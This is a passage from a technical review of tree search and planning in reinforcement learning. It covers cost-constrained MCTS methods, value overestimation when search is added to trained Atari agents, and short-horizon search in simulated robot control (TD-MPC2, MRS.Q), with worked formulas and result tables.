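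The iteration counts overstate the saving in computing time. They leave out the training phase, and each expansion in C-MCTS requires predictions from several networks. The researchers did not compare running times, because they wrote C-MCTS in Python and CC-MCP was in C++.

Lee's CC-MCP is also a weak baseline in some respects. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) found in *Threshold UCT* that it was often far too cautious. In a simulation of maintenance work in Manhattan, it stayed within the cost limit by refusing almost every job, and it earned as little as a tenth of the reward of their own method.

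On the grid with eight rocks, the average cost went over the limit when σ_max was 0.1. When σ_max was 0.5, the average stayed within the limit and far fewer episodes exceeded it. The stricter threshold did worse because it made the program ignore most predictions and expand branches it should have pruned. In this problem, acting on doubtful predictions was safer than ignoring them, even when their standard deviation was as high as half the cost limit. Pruning whenever a prediction was in doubt might have been safer still, but the researchers did not test it.

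### Two kinds of simulator error

The second test problem, Safe Gridworld, is an eight-by-eight grid with a block of unsafe squares between the start and the goal. The cost limit is zero, so the agent must never enter the unsafe squares. Wind in eight squares at the top pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3. The planning simulator has no wind, while the simulator used to train the critic has wind with probability 0.25.

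CC-MCP, with 2^20 iterations, used both the route along the top and the route up the right side. Both look safe in a simulator without wind, but the wind sometimes blew the agent into unsafe squares on the top route. C-MCTS needed only 2^9 iterations and stayed in the two right-hand columns, with no violations in 100 episodes.

This shows that a critic can correct for a bad planning model. It doesn't test the critic in unfamiliar states, because the critic had trained with wind of almost the right strength.

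In a Rocksample experiment, the researchers instead put the error in the training simulator, by making the rover's sensor look more reliable than it was. They compared maximum errors of 11.7% and 32.5% in the sensor's accuracy. The agent was less safe with the larger error because the critic had learned to rely too heavily on the measurements. The networks in an ensemble might not disagree about such a mistake, since they all learned from the same faulty simulator.

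### Does repeated training make the critic safe?

Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that their training process eventually produces an agent that stays within the cost limit. If the critic overestimates the cost of an action, the search prunes it, which is safe but may reduce reward. If the critic underestimates the cost, the agent may take the action in the accurate simulator and exceed the limit. The next round of training includes that episode, which raises the estimate. They argue that every underestimate the agent encounters eventually becomes an overestimate.

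The argument covers only actions the agent tries in the training simulator. If a dangerous action never comes up there, its low risk estimate remains, and a different environment may lead the agent to it. Rare accidents cause the same problem. If an action causes harm in one in 1,000 episodes, a test of 100 episodes will miss it about 90% of the time.

It also assumes that each round of training corrects the bad estimates without making good ones worse. Neural networks don't guarantee this, because the same weights produce the predictions for every state, so raising one estimate can lower another. Even a corrected average may have no effect, because the program doesn't use it if the networks still disagree.

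Overestimates have no comparable correction, because a pruned action, like the robot's unvisited cell L, produces no further data. Changing λ doesn't help, because the critic prunes the branch before λ can affect the choice. The search considers the action again only if a later version of the critic happens to give it a lower estimate or the networks' estimates for it begin to diverge.

Data collection continues until the average cost is just under the limit. This would reveal a critic that prunes almost everything, but not one that prunes a single good route. On Rocksample, such pruning probably did little harm, since C-MCTS earned about as much reward as ordinary search with the best λ. The argument guarantees only that the agent will stay within the limit, not that it will earn much reward.

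### ConstrainedZero and its moving threshold

A limit on average cost works better for fuel or measurements than for crashes. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024) instead limits the probability that an episode ends in failure. It extends AlphaZero's approach to problems in which the agent can't fully observe its situation and plans from a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states. Its network predicts a policy, a value and the probability of failure from each belief. Training labels every step of a failed episode as a failure.

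The search combines these predictions with the failures that occur in simulation. If an action has a 1% chance of immediate failure and the network predicts a 2% chance of failure afterwards, the combined estimate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. The full formula can also give later failures less weight. The search averages these estimates over its simulations, as it does rewards, and applies PUCT only to actions whose failure estimate F is below a threshold.

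A fixed threshold could exclude every action, so the program adjusts it at each node. With a target failure probability p₀, a threshold θ and a step size η, each new estimate changes the threshold as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta + \eta(1-p_0) & \text{if } F > \theta \\ \theta - \eta p_0 & \text{if } F \le \theta \end{cases}$$

The program then moves θ into the range between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions it has tried, and never applies a threshold below p₀. Suppose the target is 1% and the three actions at a node have failure estimates of 20%, 30% and 60%. The threshold rises to at least 20%, so the search can always choose the least dangerous action. This is sensible when every option is bad, but the target is therefore not a hard limit.

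The update comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a statistical method for adjusting prediction ranges as new data arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candes, 2021) proved that over long periods the share of values outside the range approaches a chosen target, whatever process generates the data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than those of standard conformal methods because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

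The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic, but it is weak here. After T updates, the threshold has changed by ηT times the difference between the observed share of exceedances and p₀. The threshold can move by only about 1 in total, so that difference is at most about 1/(ηT). ConstrainedZero uses η = 0.00001, so a single node would need about 10 million updates to bring this bound below one percentage point. The step that moves θ into the range of observed estimates also invalidates the calculation.

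Even with enough updates, the result would describe only how often the program's own estimates exceed the threshold, not how often the agent fails. If every estimate were ten times too low, the threshold would adapt to the low estimates. In an unfamiliar belief, the network might predict a 0.1% risk when the true risk is 30%, and the action would pass the check unless the search found the failure in simulation. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can cause deviations from the target.

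They tested the program on three problems. In LightDark, the agent has to work out its position from noisy observations and stop at the origin. In the second problem, an aircraft avoids a collision, and in the third, an operator stores carbon dioxide underground without leaks. Each result below comes from 100 episodes:

| Problem | Target failure rate | With adaptation: failures | With adaptation: return | Fixed threshold: failures | Fixed threshold: return |
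|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 66% | 27.47 |
| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | −0.74 | 3% | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 2.62 | 69% | 6.18 |

A fixed threshold led to far more failures, which is surprising because it sounds stricter. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fixed threshold not responding to the outcomes of actions. The program's scoring method suggests a more specific cause. The program multiplies the score of any action above the threshold by zero, so if all the actions are above it, they tie at zero and the search no longer prefers the safer ones. The adaptive threshold always leaves at least the safest action with its normal score.

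The tests are too small to confirm a 1% failure rate. Even with no failures in 100 episodes, the true rate could be almost 3% at 95% confidence.

### A bound on the probability of failure

Another approach trains the critic to overestimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents this method for robots that learn by trial and error, without tree search. Training reduces the critic's prediction error while raising its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already in the data. The robot draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times.

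After each policy update, the following bound on the probability of failure holds with high probability:

$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{D}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here χ is the chosen limit, and ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a finite sample. D is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much the policy's actions raise the risk. In the last term, δ limits how far the new policy can differ from the old one, and κ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. More overestimation lowers the bound, and a larger policy change raises it.

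The bound can easily exceed 1, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01, the last term is 14, and D would have to be about 0.14 to cancel it. Since κ depends on the new policy, nobody can calculate it before the update, so the guarantee uses its worst possible value, 2. The last term is then 2,800 and D would have to be 28, but a difference of this kind between probabilities can't exceed 2. For the guarantee to work with this discount factor, δ would have to be below about 0.00005, which allows only tiny policy updates.

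D is also an average over states that an earlier policy visited, so it can hide a large error in a rare state, as the average error did for cell L. If the critic overestimates the risk by 0.02 in 99 states and underestimates it by 0.9 in one, it still overestimates the risk by about 0.01 on average.

The proof assumes that every action the robot takes has passed the check, but if all 100 draws fail, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The check can also become impossible to pass, because its threshold is χ minus the recent failure rate, multiplied by (1 − γ). If χ is 3% and the robot has recently failed in 5% of episodes, the threshold is negative, and no probability can be below it.

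In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier approaches. One earlier approach, which used an ordinary ensemble as its critic, also eventually reached almost no failures, but the conservative critic did so much earlier. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate at the start of training. Overestimating risk helped the robots in these tasks, but the experiments don't show how such a critic would affect a tree search, where any overestimate could prune a branch.

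### Searching without a learned critic

Some later methods avoid the problem of an unreliable critic by estimating risk during the search. Kurečka and colleagues' Threshold UCT keeps a curve at each node of the reward available at each level of expected cost. If the remaining cost limit falls between two points on the curve, it chooses randomly between the corresponding actions so that their average cost equals the limit.

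It also counts risks the agent took without incurring a cost. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the agent takes a gamble with a 50% chance of costing 1. The gamble uses up the whole allowance, even if the agent is lucky. A program that subtracts only incurred costs would let a lucky agent take the same gamble again, which raises the expected total cost to 0.75. Kurečka and colleagues found related errors in how Lee's algorithm and another earlier method updated their limits.

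Threshold UCT keeps the expected cost within any chosen margin of the limit, provided it runs enough simulations per decision and some policy can satisfy the limit. In the Manhattan simulation, it earned high rewards and met the limit in about 74% of settings with only about 390 simulations per decision. In the other settings, the excess cost was small enough to pass a looser statistical test.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to ConstrainedZero's use of a network trained in advance because its error is unknown when real data differ from simulated data. Their search removes unsafe actions as it finds them, along with their rewards from the averages higher up the tree. Suppose a node has one simulation through a safe action worth 5 and one through an unsafe action worth 20, for an average of 12.5.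 Pruning lowers the average to 5, so the unsafe reward no longer makes the search favor that node. The search can stop at any time and return an action that is safe according to the tree it has built. It can still miss dangers that are outside that tree or absent from the model that generates it.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes. If 95 episodes in 100 have a cost of 0 and five have a cost of 10, the overall average is 0.5, but the average of the worst ten is 5. The paper's first method, CVaR-MCTS, estimates the average of the worst outcomes from simulations. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate for the worst tenth is off by at most 0.1, the paper's theorem requires about 148,000 visits to every internal node.

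Their second method, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin proportional to ε₀/√N to the estimated cost at each state, where N is the number of visits and ε₀ sets the margin's initial size. The search is therefore more cautious in states it has rarely visited, whereas C-MCTS does not use its critic's estimates when the networks disagree. The guarantee depends strongly on ε₀. Even after many simulations, it is about 99.9% with ε₀ = 2 but only 73% with ε₀ = 1, and there is no guarantee with ε₀ = 0.5.

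In four simulated driving tasks, W-MCTS had the highest rewards and the lowest costs of seven methods. On the motorway, its average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes was 0.236, compared with 0.563 for a baseline the paper calls C-MCTS. The paper's description of C-MCTS fits the method by Parthasarathy and colleagues, but the citation is to Lee's, so it is unclear which one the researchers tested. It is also unclear whether W-MCTS met the cost limit of 4 over 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. If the reported costs are totals, every method met the limit, including ordinary tree search, but if they are averages per step, none did.

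The margin in W-MCTS also depends on how often the search visits a state, not on how well training covered that state. If a learned model is inaccurate for a state and the search visits it 10,000 times, the margin shrinks to a hundredth of its initial size while the model's error stays the same.

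## Atari agents that played worse when given tree search

C-MCTS can prune a good branch because its critic scores it wrongly. A search that opens every branch avoids this mistake but still depends on its evaluator's estimates at the leaves. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) added this kind of search to agents that already played Atari games well. Many of the agents then played worse, even though the search used an exact simulator. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar drop. Hallak and colleagues added a mathematical explanation and a correction.

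### Searching every sequence of actions

The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate each action's value from the screen. Without search, a Rainbow agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers used publicly available agents trained on 50 million frames and did not train them further.

The search tried every sequence of d actions in the simulator. It scored each sequence by adding the discounted rewards along the way to the agent's discounted value estimate for the final state, then played the first action of the best sequence. A depth of four gives 256 sequences in a game with four actions and 104,976 in *Frostbite*, which has 18. Each action lasts four frames, so a four-step search looks only about a quarter of a second ahead.

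Tree search lowered scores in various games and at various depths, sometimes to the level of random play, even though the simulator made no errors and the search skipped no actions. Scores fell most at depth one, and *Frostbite* had the largest drop.

### A falling ball in *Breakout*

In one *Breakout* frame, the ball is dropping and the agent should move its paddle left. The agent's estimates for the current state favour left, but the one-step search moves right, because the state after moving left has the lowest estimates of any possible next state.

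Those low estimates are reasonable, since the agent is about to lose the game. By the end of training, the agent nearly always moved left in positions like this, so it had learned what usually follows that move. It had rarely seen what follows the other actions, and its estimates for them had drifted up towards the higher values typical of other states. The search therefore compared a realistic low estimate for moving left with inflated estimates for several other actions.

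Without search, the agent is less exposed to this problem because during training it acts on its estimates and can correct them. If it overestimated the value of moving right in the current state, it would move right, do badly and learn a lower value. It can't correct its estimates for the states beyond that move in this way if it never visits them.

To check this explanation, Hallak and colleagues measured the *Bellman error*, the difference between an action's estimated value and the estimate one step later. For example, an action might have an estimate of 5, earn a reward of 1 and lead to a state whose best estimate is 6. With a discount of 0.99, the later estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the error is 1.94. In *Breakout*, the average error over 200 episodes was 1.5 times as large for the actions the agent rejected as for those it chose. In *Frostbite*, it was twice as large.

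The agent and its one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in *Breakout* and 1.96% in *Frostbite*. Random choices would have matched the agent's more often, about 25% and 5.6% of the time, so the search was biased against the agent's choices. Larger random errors could account for this. If all the actions were equally good and the errors differed by the measured ratios, the agent and the search would agree in about 20% of states in *Breakout* and 0.5% in *Frostbite*.

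### Why noisier estimates look better

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this *maximization bias*, or the optimizer's curse, and illustrates it with a choice between two actions. One ends the task with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards vary around an average of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The second action is slightly worse, but if an agent samples ten of those further actions once each, the best result will average about 1.4.

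The bias grows with the number of estimates and with their noise. A tree search takes the maximum over all its leaves, most of which lie on branches the agent would not have chosen, where the estimates are noisier. In the four-cell example, expanding the overestimated cell R revealed its true value. But a fixed-depth search does not expand its leaves, so it acts on the highest estimate without checking it.

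Hallak and colleagues calculated the size of this effect under two assumptions:

1. Each leaf estimate equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with an average of zero. The noise has standard deviation σ_o if the first action is the agent's own choice, and a larger one, σ_e, otherwise.
2. All sequences that begin with the agent's choice have the same total reward and the same true value at the end. All the other sequences also share one reward and one value, which may differ from the first pair.

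The first assumption treats every sequence that begins with the agent's preferred action as familiar, although in a four-step tree with four actions, only one of those 64 sequences follows the agent's policy at every step. The second assumption deliberately describes a bad case, in which rewards inside the tree don't help choose among the leaves.

Under these assumptions, maximising raises the estimate for the other actions by more than it raises the estimate for the agent's choice. With A actions and depth d, the difference is approximately

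$$\text{gap} \;\approx\; \sqrt{2\ln A}\,\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{d}-\sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\right)-\frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}$$

For four actions, a depth of four, σ_o = 1 and σ_e = 2, this comes to

$$1.665 \times (4-1.732)-0.5 \approx 3.3$$

The estimates are four steps ahead, so a discount of 0.99 reduces the gap to about 3.1. An action less than 3.1 worse than the agent's choice will look better on average. If the agent's choice is worth 10 and the others are worth 8, the search will on average score the agent's choice at about 12.3 and the others at about 13.4.

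The proof also treats the errors at different leaves as independent. Many leaves in an Atari search show nearly identical screens, so a network probably makes similar errors on them. The maximum of 192 such estimates behaves like the maximum of far fewer independent ones, so the real gap would be smaller.

### Subtracting the bias

*Bellman-corrected tree search* subtracts the discounted gap from the score of every action except the agent's own choice. In the example, this lowers the other actions' expected score from 13.4 to 10.3 and restores the true difference of 2. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, the agent's choice then has the higher expected score exactly when it is better.

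Noise can still cause a mistake in any particular state. If Δ is the true difference in value between the agent's choice and the best alternative, the probability that the corrected search picks the worse one is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{6\,d\,\ln A\;\Delta^2}{\gamma^{2d}\,\pi^2\,(\sigma_o^2+\sigma_e^2)}\right)^{-1}$$

where π is the number 3.14, not a policy. With the same noise levels, the bound is 58% for a difference of 1 and 13% for a difference of 3. Searching eight steps deep instead of four lowers the 58% to 39%, because under these assumptions the maximum over more leaves varies less.

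Hallak and colleagues say this result explains why uncorrected search did worst at depth one, but the bound applies only to the corrected search and assumes many leaves on each branch. The gap also suggests the opposite pattern. With the example's noise levels, it is only about 1.7 at depth one, and even after discounting it grows until a depth of about 50. A more likely reason is that deeper searches collect more real rewards, a benefit that the second assumption rules out.

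The correction depends on how noisy the estimates are. The program treats an action's current estimate and the estimate one step later as two samples of the same quantity. If they differ by δ, their sample variance is δ²/2, so the standard deviation is |δ|/√2. The program gets σ_o from the Bellman error of the agent's choice and σ_e from the average Bellman error of the other actions. The search already computes these errors at its first level, so the correction needs no extra training.

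However, two samples are very few, and the correction can change sign. With four actions and a depth of four, if the agent's choice happens to have a Bellman error more than about 1.2 times the average for the others, the formula raises the scores of the less familiar actions instead of lowering them. The approximation is also poor at depth one, where it gives a gap of 2.8 in the example instead of 1.7.

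### Results with a tuned correction

The researchers compared plain and corrected search at depths one to four, using the median score over 200 episodes. Corrected search did better at every depth in every game except *Asteroids*, where plain search did just as well. The scores of corrected search rose with each extra step. It beat the original agents at depth one, and at depth four it often more than doubled their scores, with a score about five times as high in *Beam Rider*.

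These results don't test the formula on its own, because the researchers multiplied the correction by a constant that they tuned for performance. Setting the constant to zero gives plain search, and setting it very high makes the search always follow the agent's choice. Tuning it on a game should therefore do at least about as well as the better of those two. That can explain why corrected search avoided the worst failures, but not why it doubled the original agents' scores, since the search had to choose different actions from the agent in the right places to do that.

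### When the errors are not random

The correction removes the bias from taking a maximum over noise, but not errors that all point in the same direction. Suppose every estimate on the less familiar branches in the example is also 5 too high. The correction subtracts 3.1 as before, but those branches are still overvalued by 4.8 after discounting. If the estimates are 5 too low instead, the search will miss an unfamiliar action that is up to 4.8 better.

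Hallak and colleagues argue that errors average out to zero because training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. But this equal penalty only keeps the network close to its training targets, which can be biased. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that Q-learning systematically overestimates values because it builds its targets by taking a maximum over noisy estimates, and that it passes the error back to earlier states. Rainbow uses Double DQN, which only partly fixes this. The error in the *Breakout* frame also looks systematic, since Hallak and colleagues attribute it to poorly sampled values drifting upwards.

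The Bellman error may not reveal such a problem. If an unfamiliar state is worth 10 but the network values both it and the next state at about 20, the two estimates agree and the Bellman error is close to zero. The program would then treat the state's estimate as reliable even though it is too high by about 10. This could happen throughout a region that training never covered.

The worst-case bound from the first section does not need the assumption about averages, and it holds for systematic errors. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a more general form of it. For four steps and a discount of 0.99, the bound on the loss is about 49 times the evaluator's largest error, which is too loose to guarantee that search will improve an agent.

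In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) studied systematic errors in small mazes. Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end. They trained AlphaZero agents on one arrangement, then moved the gaps and gave the search an exact model of the new maze. When both gaps switched sides, ordinary AlphaZero search scored poorly, and larger search budgets barely helped.

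The network still gave high values to cells near the old gaps. Bumping into a closed gap left the agent where it was and carried no penalty, so the search could repeat the move many times. Discounting lowered the value by only 5% per repetition, and running more simulations added more copies of the same wrong estimate.

Tamassia and Böhmer's remedy was a search that dropped its exploration bonus, kept the useful part of its tree after each move, and could not return to a state already on the current path. With all three changes, the agents played almost optimally even on small budgets. Without the ban on loops, their scores on the reversed mazes stayed close to zero at every budget tested. The ban works because a path that can't repeat a cell soon has to leave the overvalued area, which lets the search find the real route. This was easy in a grid of 64 cells, and they leave larger and less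 predictable environments to future work.

### Training with the same search

Hallak and colleagues also trained new DQN agents that chose every action with plain tree search. These agents needed no correction, probably because they learned from the results of the actions that the search chose. If the search overestimated a branch, the agent took it, received less reward than expected and lowered the estimate. The leaves that the search compared were also more likely to resemble states from training.

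Each search agent trained for two days on the same hardware. At depth four, that was enough for only about a million frames, compared with 30 million without search. For comparison, the researchers used published scores for ordinary DQN and Rainbow after about 30 million frames:

| Game | DQN | Rainbow | Search, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asteroids* | 1,664 | 1,594 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
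| *Breakout* | 377 | 327 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| *Ms. Pacman* | 2,398 | 3,600 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,132 | 2,162 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| *Video Pinball* | 163,720 | 641,235 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

At depth four, the search agents beat ordinary DQN in all five games and Rainbow in four. The comparison favours the search agents because they could use the simulator in both training and the final test. Deeper search sometimes lowered scores, as in *Breakout* at depth three and *Video Pinball* at depth four. One-step search also did worse than ordinary DQN in *Ms. Pacman* and *Space Invaders*, though the researchers did not measure whether overestimation was the cause.

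*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) trained DQN agents with the same kind of exhaustive search, but let the depth vary from state to state and learned a separate value function for each depth. These agents did better than agents with any fixed depth from zero to three in *Video Pinball* and *Tutankham*, and about as well as those with the best fixed depth in *Solaris* and *Berzerk*.

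### Changing the search after training

An agent trained with one kind of search may make estimates that are unreliable under another kind. Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero agents in 2020, which had trained with a search guided by a learned policy. When the researchers replaced this search with a breadth-first one that ignored the policy, performance collapsed with any amount of search. This happened even when they replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, so the model's errors could not be the only cause.

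The clearest example was Sokoban, where a breadth-first search with five expansions did much worse than following the learned policy without search. Sokoban has five actions, so this search looks at the result of each action once and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that the value function was least accurate after actions the policy rarely took. Hallak and colleagues later developed the same explanation for Rainbow.

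Later studies support parts of this explanation, though none repeats the Rainbow experiment in discrete tree search. The maze agents show that an exact model can't quickly overcome wrong values, but that study changed the environment after training. The failures that He and colleagues found with a uniform prior resemble the breadth-first result, but their search did not use a value function. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that overestimation could make search harmful in simulated robot control despite an accurate model.

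Keeping the learned policy in the search prevented the collapse. Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents generally played slightly better with the exact simulator and up to 625 simulations than with their usual search, and their score in *Ms. Pacman* more than doubled. This protection was limited in unfamiliar states. When the researchers trained agents on at most 100 mazes in a simplified version of *Pacman* and tested them on new ones, planning with the exact simulator helped at first, but scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

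## Short searches in simulated robot control

The Atari search tried every sequence of actions, but a robot's motors accept any value within a range, so a search can't try every sequence. Programs that control simulated robots usually sample some sequences instead and look only a few steps ahead. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presented a leading program of this kind and tested it on 104 tasks, including making a humanoid walk, making a dog run and picking up objects.

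### How TD-MPC2 chooses an action

TD-MPC2 turns each observation into a hidden state, as MuZero does, and uses a learned model to predict the rewards and hidden states that follow. At every time step it draws 512 sequences of three actions. A learned policy supplies 24 of them, and the rest vary randomly around the previous plan, moved along by one step. Each sequence gets the score

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3\,Q\big(z_3,\pi(z_3)\big)$$

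Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards, and z₃ is the predicted state after three steps. Q is the learned value function, applied to the action π(z₃) that the policy would take there. The program keeps the 64 best sequences, averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and draws new samples around the average. After six rounds it executes only the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again.

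This procedure samples trajectories that share no nodes instead of building a tree, so the program keeps no visit counts and can't return to a promising branch and extend it. It also lacks UCT's guarantee of eventually trying a neglected branch. The limits on the horizon and the number of samples hold exactly, and the earlier findings about leaf estimates still apply. With γ = 0.99, three steps leave 97% of the value function's error in the score. Even with a perfect model and a perfect search over those three steps, the bound from the first section allows a loss of up to 65 times the largest error. The program also picks from the top of about 3,000 noisy scores, so the bias of a maximum applies.

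### A chain with one good sequence

A longer horizon would reduce the program's reliance on the value function, but random sampling quickly becomes useless as the horizon grows. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward, and all the others send it to a dead end that it can't leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. With A actions, a horizon of n steps and m random sequences, the probability that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

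$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With ten actions and 1,000 sequences, this probability is 0.63 for three steps, about 0.1 for four and one in ten million for ten. The model and the value function in this example are both perfect, so an agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would reach the end every time.

Drawing more samples around the best ones, as TD-MPC2 does, wouldn't help here, because every failed sequence scores zero and the scores therefore don't show where to look. A good policy would help a great deal. If it gave each correct action a probability of 0.9, a ten-step sequence would succeed with probability 0.35, and 24 samples would almost certainly include one that works. But as in Levin tree search, one badly misjudged step can make the search miss the solution. Lowering just one of those ten probabilities to 0.001 would reduce the chance that any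 of the 24 samples succeeded to about 0.9%.

Real control tasks are more forgiving because many similar movements work about equally well, but the number of samples still matters. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) describes a controller that normally draws 1,000 samples over 20 steps. It performed worse with fewer samples and needed more as the horizon grew.

### The same search in two agents

Chang and colleagues then tested whether an accurate model is enough to make a short search useful. They compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but uses it only to form a better internal description of each state. MR.Q normally acts on its policy without searching. They added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, removed it from TD-MPC2, and measured how each agent's score changed.

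Search lowered MR.Q's score on all 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. The largest drop was 757 points, on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up. Search raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of the 12 tasks, including a gain of 234 points on the same humanoid task. The exception was a task in which a simulated dog has to stand, where search lowered TD-MPC2's score by 349 points. Search helped TD-MPC2 on only one of five tasks from Gym, an older benchmark.

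A worse model can't easily explain MR.Q's losses, since its prediction error was lower than TD-MPC2's on nine of the 12 tasks. But the researchers measured these errors along the paths the trained agents took. A search also scores hundreds of sequences that the agent never executes, and the model could be much less accurate on those.

Search tended to do harm where values were overestimated. The researchers took 50 situations per task, ran the simulator 100 times from each, and compared the average return with the value function's estimate. Adding search to MR.Q made its values too high in nearly every task. Search helped MR.Q only on Ant, a four-legged walker, which was also the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2's values were generally more accurate, but far too high on the dog-standing task and the four Gym tasks where search hurt it.

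### Learning about actions the robot never takes

Chang and colleagues attribute the overestimation to a mismatch between the actions that produce the training data and the actions that the value function has to judge. Both agents learn from stored steps, each with a state s, the robot's action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

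When the agent searches, the search chooses the action a, but the policy still chooses the action π(s′) in the target. If the search never chooses π(s′) in states like s′, the data contain no evidence of that action's value.

Suppose a humanoid's policy favours a long stride whose true value is 3, but the value function estimates it at 9. The search looks three steps ahead, predicts that the long stride will make the humanoid stumble, and chooses a short stride worth 5 instead. The humanoid walks well but never tries the long stride, so its experience never corrects the estimate. Training still uses that estimate as a target, which raises the estimates of earlier states too.

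*TD-M(PC)²* gives a similar example with six states and two possible end states, one of them overvalued. An agent that starts on the left can see the real rewards one step ahead, so it avoids the overvalued end and never learns its true value. When it later starts on the right, the same error misleads it. An agent without lookahead would have gone straight to the overvalued end and corrected the error. Lookahead exposed an overestimate in the four-cell example, but here it does so only inside the search, and the network that made the estimate is not corrected.

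The same paper measured how much TD-MPC2's value function overestimated the value of its own policy. The error was 15% for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with hands, which has 61.

Value estimates can also be too low. In a *Dream-MPC* (2026) experiment, TD-MPC2 trained without search greatly underestimated its returns and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Training with search made the errors much smaller, probably because the random samples led the agent to try better actions. Search can therefore improve the data in one respect while leaving the policy's own actions untested.

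Using the search's choice in the target as well would remove the mismatch. Chang and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation. Each training update uses 256 stored steps, and every step would need its own search.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

The proposed remedy, an agent called MRS.Q, adds TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates as the value of the policy's action, both in the training targets and at the end of each sequence in the search.

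For example, suppose the ten estimates for a familiar movement lie between 7.8 and 8.2, and those for an unfamiliar one lie between 4 and 16, with an average of 10. A search that used averages would choose the unfamiliar movement. One that used the lowest estimates would compare 7.8 with 4 and choose the familiar movement. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. C-MCTS ignores its critic when the ensemble disagrees, whereas in MRS.Q disagreement lowers a movement's score.

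As with C-MCTS, the ensemble gives no protection when all its networks make the same mistake. It can also make the search miss good options. If the unfamiliar movement in the example is really worth 12, the search passes over it, and the agent may never collect the data that would raise the estimate.

Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks, with ten training runs per task and a million steps per run. HumanoidBench, the hardest benchmark, has versions with and without hands. Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, and the other scores are average returns divided by 1,000:

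| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The clearest gain was for humanoids with hands, although plain search had already helped MR.Q somewhat there. On DeepMind Control, MRS.Q recovered most of what plain search had lost but still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search. The researchers suggest that overestimation is less severe on that benchmark because rewards arrive steadily and episodes don't end early.

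The search also makes training much slower. On one Gym task, MRS.Q took 53 hours to train and MR.Q took 10. MR.Q with ten value functions but no search took 16 hours, so the search accounted for most of the extra time.

Changing one part of MRS.Q at a time gives more direct evidence about overestimation than the earlier correlation does:

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
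|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
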